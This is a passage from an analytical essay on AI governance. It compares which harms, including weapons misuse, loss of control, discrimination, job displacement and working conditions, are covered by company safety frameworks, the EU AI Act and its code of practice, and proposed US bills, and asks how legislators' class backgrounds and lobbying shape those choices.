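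In 2025, a committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, drafted India's national guidelines on AI governance. The guidelines list loss of control among the risks, along with discrimination and malicious use.

These researchers are also highly educated, and some have close ties to Western safety organisations. Abungu has worked with researchers on existential risk at Cambridge. Their agreement with Western colleagues may therefore reflect a shared community more than the interests of poor Kenyans or Indians. But the same doubt applies to African academics who share the priorities of Western AI ethics, and it doesn't refute the argument about hospitals.

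A stronger objection is cost, since a health ministry that can't afford enough nurses has good reason to leave the control of superintelligence to the countries building it. Abungu's argument is most convincing where preparation also helps with ordinary problems, as better disease surveillance would. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), by Segun, Adams and colleagues, combines concerns in this way. It covers election deepfakes, disruption to work and dependence on foreign technology, and proposes an African AI safety institute and tests in more than 25 African languages. Its definition of safety is much closer to the broad one Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend than to the one most Western safety organisations use.

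## Which harms reach company policies and law

The rules that require someone to act on harms from AI cover quite different harms. AI companies write their own safety policies. The European Union (EU) has an AI law and a code of practice that helps companies comply with part of it. Members of the US Congress have also proposed AI laws.

### Company safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a policy that describes dangerous capabilities and what the company will do if a model has them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for AI that could sabotage important work, automate research, or help people make chemical or biological weapons. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned AI. Both companies say they handle other risks elsewhere, but the harms these policies leave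 out can't trigger the policies' safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company chooses which risks to track, which makes it easier to see why job loss is missing. The framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe and impossible with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

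Job loss might be severe enough to meet OpenAI's severity criterion. A 2% fall in American wages would cost workers more than $200 billion a year, although OpenAI might not count that as economic damage if companies' profits rose by as much. The measurability criterion is harder to meet, because a test can show that a model does a clerk's tasks but not that her employer will dismiss her. The biggest obstacle is the last criterion, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because job losses usually build up over years and governments can respond with benefits or retraining. Discrimination would probably fail the criterion that a risk be new since 2021, because hiring software was already rejecting people unfairly before then.

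None of these criteria refers to who suffers, and they would exclude job losses among programmers as readily as those among clerks. But they favour sudden harms over slow ones, and they cover whether a remedy is feasible but not whether anyone will provide it.

OpenAI's choices matter beyond OpenAI because laws have borrowed from company policies. METR, the nonprofit that tests AI agents, first proposed policies of this kind, and companies adopted them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, but nobody had a similar template ready for job loss.

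Laws can also change which harms companies cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules, includes harmful manipulation. OpenAI's voluntary framework doesn't track manipulation, and the company doubts that testing models before release is the best way to deal with it. OpenAI probably included manipulation in the compliance document because the EU code requires it.

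### The EU AI Act and the American bills

The EU AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk because they affect people's access to jobs, credit, education or public benefits. These uses include workplace software that screens applicants, monitors performance, allocates tasks according to someone's behaviour or personal traits, or helps decide whom to promote or dismiss. Developers of such software must check their data for bias and allow for human oversight, and employers must tell workers before using it.

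The list doesn't cover displacement. AI software that a company uses to decide which of its ten clerks to dismiss is high-risk, but a chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it replaces all ten.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for systems used in hiring and worker management, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Duties for the most powerful general-purpose models began in August 2025, over two years before those for hiring software. However, one protection for workers has applied since February 2025, a ban on most software designed to read employees' emotions.

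Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three US proposals, none of which is law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people.

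| Harm | Company policies | EU code | EU high-risk list | US proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and cyber misuse | Biological at all three, cyber at least at OpenAI and Google | Yes | No | Yes, by blocking dangerous models |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Only through human oversight of listed uses | Yes, with liability in the SAFE AI draft |
| Discrimination | No | If the company judges it systemic | Yes, from December 2027 | Not a main subject |
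| Displacement | No | Not named | No | Not a main subject |
| Working conditions | No | Not named | Partly, from December 2027 | Not a main subject |
| Harms abroad | Only in a global catastrophe | Only if the risk also affects the EU market | Mainly for people dealing with the EU, such as asylum seekers | Not a main subject |

The table doesn't show how strong each rule is. Anthropic, for instance, says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if its competitors don't.

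### How the EU code sorted discrimination

People argued openly about which harms signatories of the EU code should have to address. The argument was about the section on systemic risks, which applies only to the most capable models. Nearly 1,000 participants helped draft the code. Signing it is voluntary, but gives companies an easier way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks, and job loss was not among them. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* gives the six as cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination.

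The second draft, a month later, separated the main risks from "additional risks for consideration". Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, write that this made discrimination optional, but Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* lists large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that companies still had to treat as systemic. Tech Policy Press's *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* dates the change to the third draft, published in March 2025, which kept only four compulsory risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

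Without denying that discrimination was serious, the drafters argued that other parts of the AI Act, and laws on privacy and online platforms, would deal with it better. They also read the Act as covering only risks specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, answered both arguments in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It pointed out that the AI Act itself gives bias and discrimination as examples of the risks these models pose. It also cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against it, so discrimination can increase as models become more capable.

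CDT's more practical reply about other laws was that most of the AI Act's rules on discrimination apply to finished products, not to the general-purpose models inside them. A small company that builds a hiring program on a large developer's model may have to deal with prejudice in a model it can't change and knows little about. The EU's law on online platforms requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. CDT also noted that outside assessors would check only the risks a company had selected, so if a company left out discrimination, no outsider would check for it.

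The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which took part in the drafting, also objected, warning that the draft was moving away from the spirit of the AI Act. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, argued in *EU AI Act* that the compulsory risks would exclude smaller developers and researchers. Large companies opposed strict rules and threatened not to sign the code, and the US government also tried to influence it. Torchio and Goodger cite a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, which found that industry had privileged access to the European Commission through meetings and dedicated workshops.

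The final version of July 2025 still ranks systemic risks to some extent in practice, though Torchio and Goodger welcome it for no longer doing so. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires every signatory to assess the same four risks as the third draft did. Each company must also list other possible risks, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination and "economic security", and then decide which are systemic. Companies therefore have to consider discrimination but can conclude that it isn't a systemic risk. "Economic security" could include people's livelihoods, though EU officials more often use the phrase for dependence on foreign suppliers.

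OpenAI's compliance document shows how one company used this freedom. It covers the four compulsory risks and no others.

Class doesn't explain the dispute well, since the people on both sides were mostly lawyers, academics and company staff. Employer interest explains more of it. Companies already tested for several of the compulsory risks under their own policies, so making them compulsory added relatively little work, while discrimination would have been a new obligation. But the drafters' narrow reading of the Act would have led to much the same list, even without pressure from companies.

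### Legislators' former jobs and their votes

No comparable study has tested whether class affects votes on AI, but there is good evidence about votes on economic policy. Nicholas Carnes, a political scientist, recorded the earlier careers of the 783 people who served in the US Congress between 1999 and 2008. In *White-Collar Government* (2013), he compared those careers with the members' voting scores from the AFL-CIO, a union federation, and the Chamber of Commerce, which represents business. He also analysed House votes over most of the twentieth century.

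Carnes found that legislators who had done working-class jobs voted more often for policies that unions supported, while former businesspeople voted more often for policies that business supported. The difference remained when he compared members of the same party with similar constituencies. Working-class people have made up over half of the country since the early twentieth century, but legislators who came from working-class jobs have never held more than about 2% of the seats in Congress.

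Carnes found a similar pattern in local government. He estimated that American cities would spend about $22.5 billion more a year on social assistance if their councils had the same class mix as their residents.

These results call for caution. The modern ones rest on perhaps 15 former workers, or 2% of the seats, though the older votes add more. Many working-class politicians also rose through unions, so union training could explain some of the apparent effect of having done manual work.

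Another study suggests that class origin matters much less than a legislator's own former job. Carnes and Meredith Sadin (2015), in *The "Mill Worker's Son" Heuristic*, found that voters expect politicians from working-class families to be more economically progressive, but that family background is a poor guide to how members of Congress vote. If the same is true of people who work on AI policy, recruiting more lawyers whose parents were cleaners might change little compared with recruiting former cleaners.

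### Who works on AI policy

Few legislators know much about AI, so they depend on staff and outside experts, some of whom come through fellowships. TechCongress places people with technical skills in congressional offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service also places fellows in government agencies and think tanks, partly with money from the largest funder of AI safety. Most fellows already have a professional career or a graduate degree, so the programmes widen access mainly within the professional class.

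Companies can send many more people to lobby governments. Over 450 organisations lobbied the US government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks political spending. Companies also hire former politicians. In 2025 Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, and George Osborne, a former finance minister, joined OpenAI. AI researchers also take government jobs. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024.

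The EU code gives three examples of who is qualified to test models for systemic risks: people with a PhD or published research, people who have designed a well-known test, and people with three years' experience in a relevant field. A union safety officer could qualify through experience if the risk concerned workplaces, but none of the four compulsory risks does. The code also lists interviews and community consultations as ways to learn about a model's effects, but companies can choose other methods.

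Unions have had some access to policymakers. In September 2023, three union leaders attended the US Senate's first private forum on AI, alongside about a dozen current and former technology executives. Later that year President Biden ordered the Department of Labor to write principles on AI at work, and officials consulted unions about them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In Britain, the Trades Union Congress and more than 100 other organisations and individuals complained that the Bletchley summit had marginalised the workers most affected by AI.

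Unions have generally achieved more outside AI policy. Hollywood writers won limits on studios' use of AI after a strike in 2023, and dockworkers on the American east coast won limits on port automation in their latest contract. Writers and dockworkers belong to very different classes, but both can stop work that employers urgently need. Most American clerks have no union to organize a strike, since only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to one.

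In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The next month he vetoed SB 7, a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. He said it was too broad. But he had also vetoed a stricter bill on catastrophic risk the year before, so he may simply prefer rules that require less of companies.

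### Leaving job loss to other laws

AI law may leave out job displacement because such law is a poor tool for dealing with it. A regulator can test whether a model helps someone make a weapon and block the model if it does, but no test can show how many people employers will dismiss. Blocking a model to prevent dismissals would also take it away from everyone who benefits from it.

Help for displaced workers doesn't need to depend on what displaced them. A clerk who loses her job to a chatbot needs much the same support as one whose job moved to Manila. Unemployment benefits can help both, while an AI law that compensated only the first would lead to disputes over whether AI caused each job loss.

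Tax law may also have more influence than AI law on whether companies replace people. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at over 25% but investment in equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. A company can therefore save money by automating a job even when the machine is no more productive than the worker. Changing those rates would affect every kind of automation without requiring a legal definition of AI.

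This explanation fits the displacement row of the table better than self-interest does. Professionals wrote all of these rules when AI threatened many professional jobs, yet none protects those jobs. Employer interest also fits, because AI companies would lose sales if the law discouraged customers from replacing staff.

The explanation fits working conditions much less well. The EU's high-risk list covers software that manages workers, so the American proposals could too. Labour law sometimes covers what AI law leaves out. Since 2022, California has required warehouse companies to tell workers their quotas and has banned quotas that prevent them from taking breaks. The EU has a separate directive on software that manages delivery riders and other platform workers, which member states had to put into national law by December 2026. For data labellers in Kenya, the closest European equivalent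 is a law on human rights in companies' supply chains, but the EU has delayed it and limited it to very large companies.

CDT asked whether the other laws actually cover discrimination. The same question applies to displacement, which those laws often don't cover in the United States. Companies with at least 100 employees generally have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but they don't have to say whether AI was the reason. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed requiring large companies to report layoffs caused by AI. Congress let the main programme for workers displaced by foreign competition lapse in 2022, although economists had already documented how badly those workers fared.

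Class may therefore affect the treatment of displaced workers more through welfare and tax law than through AI law. Carnes's evidence comes from votes on these subjects. A Congress with more former clerks and warehouse workers might write much the same rules on biological weapons, but it would probably provide more generous unemployment benefits.
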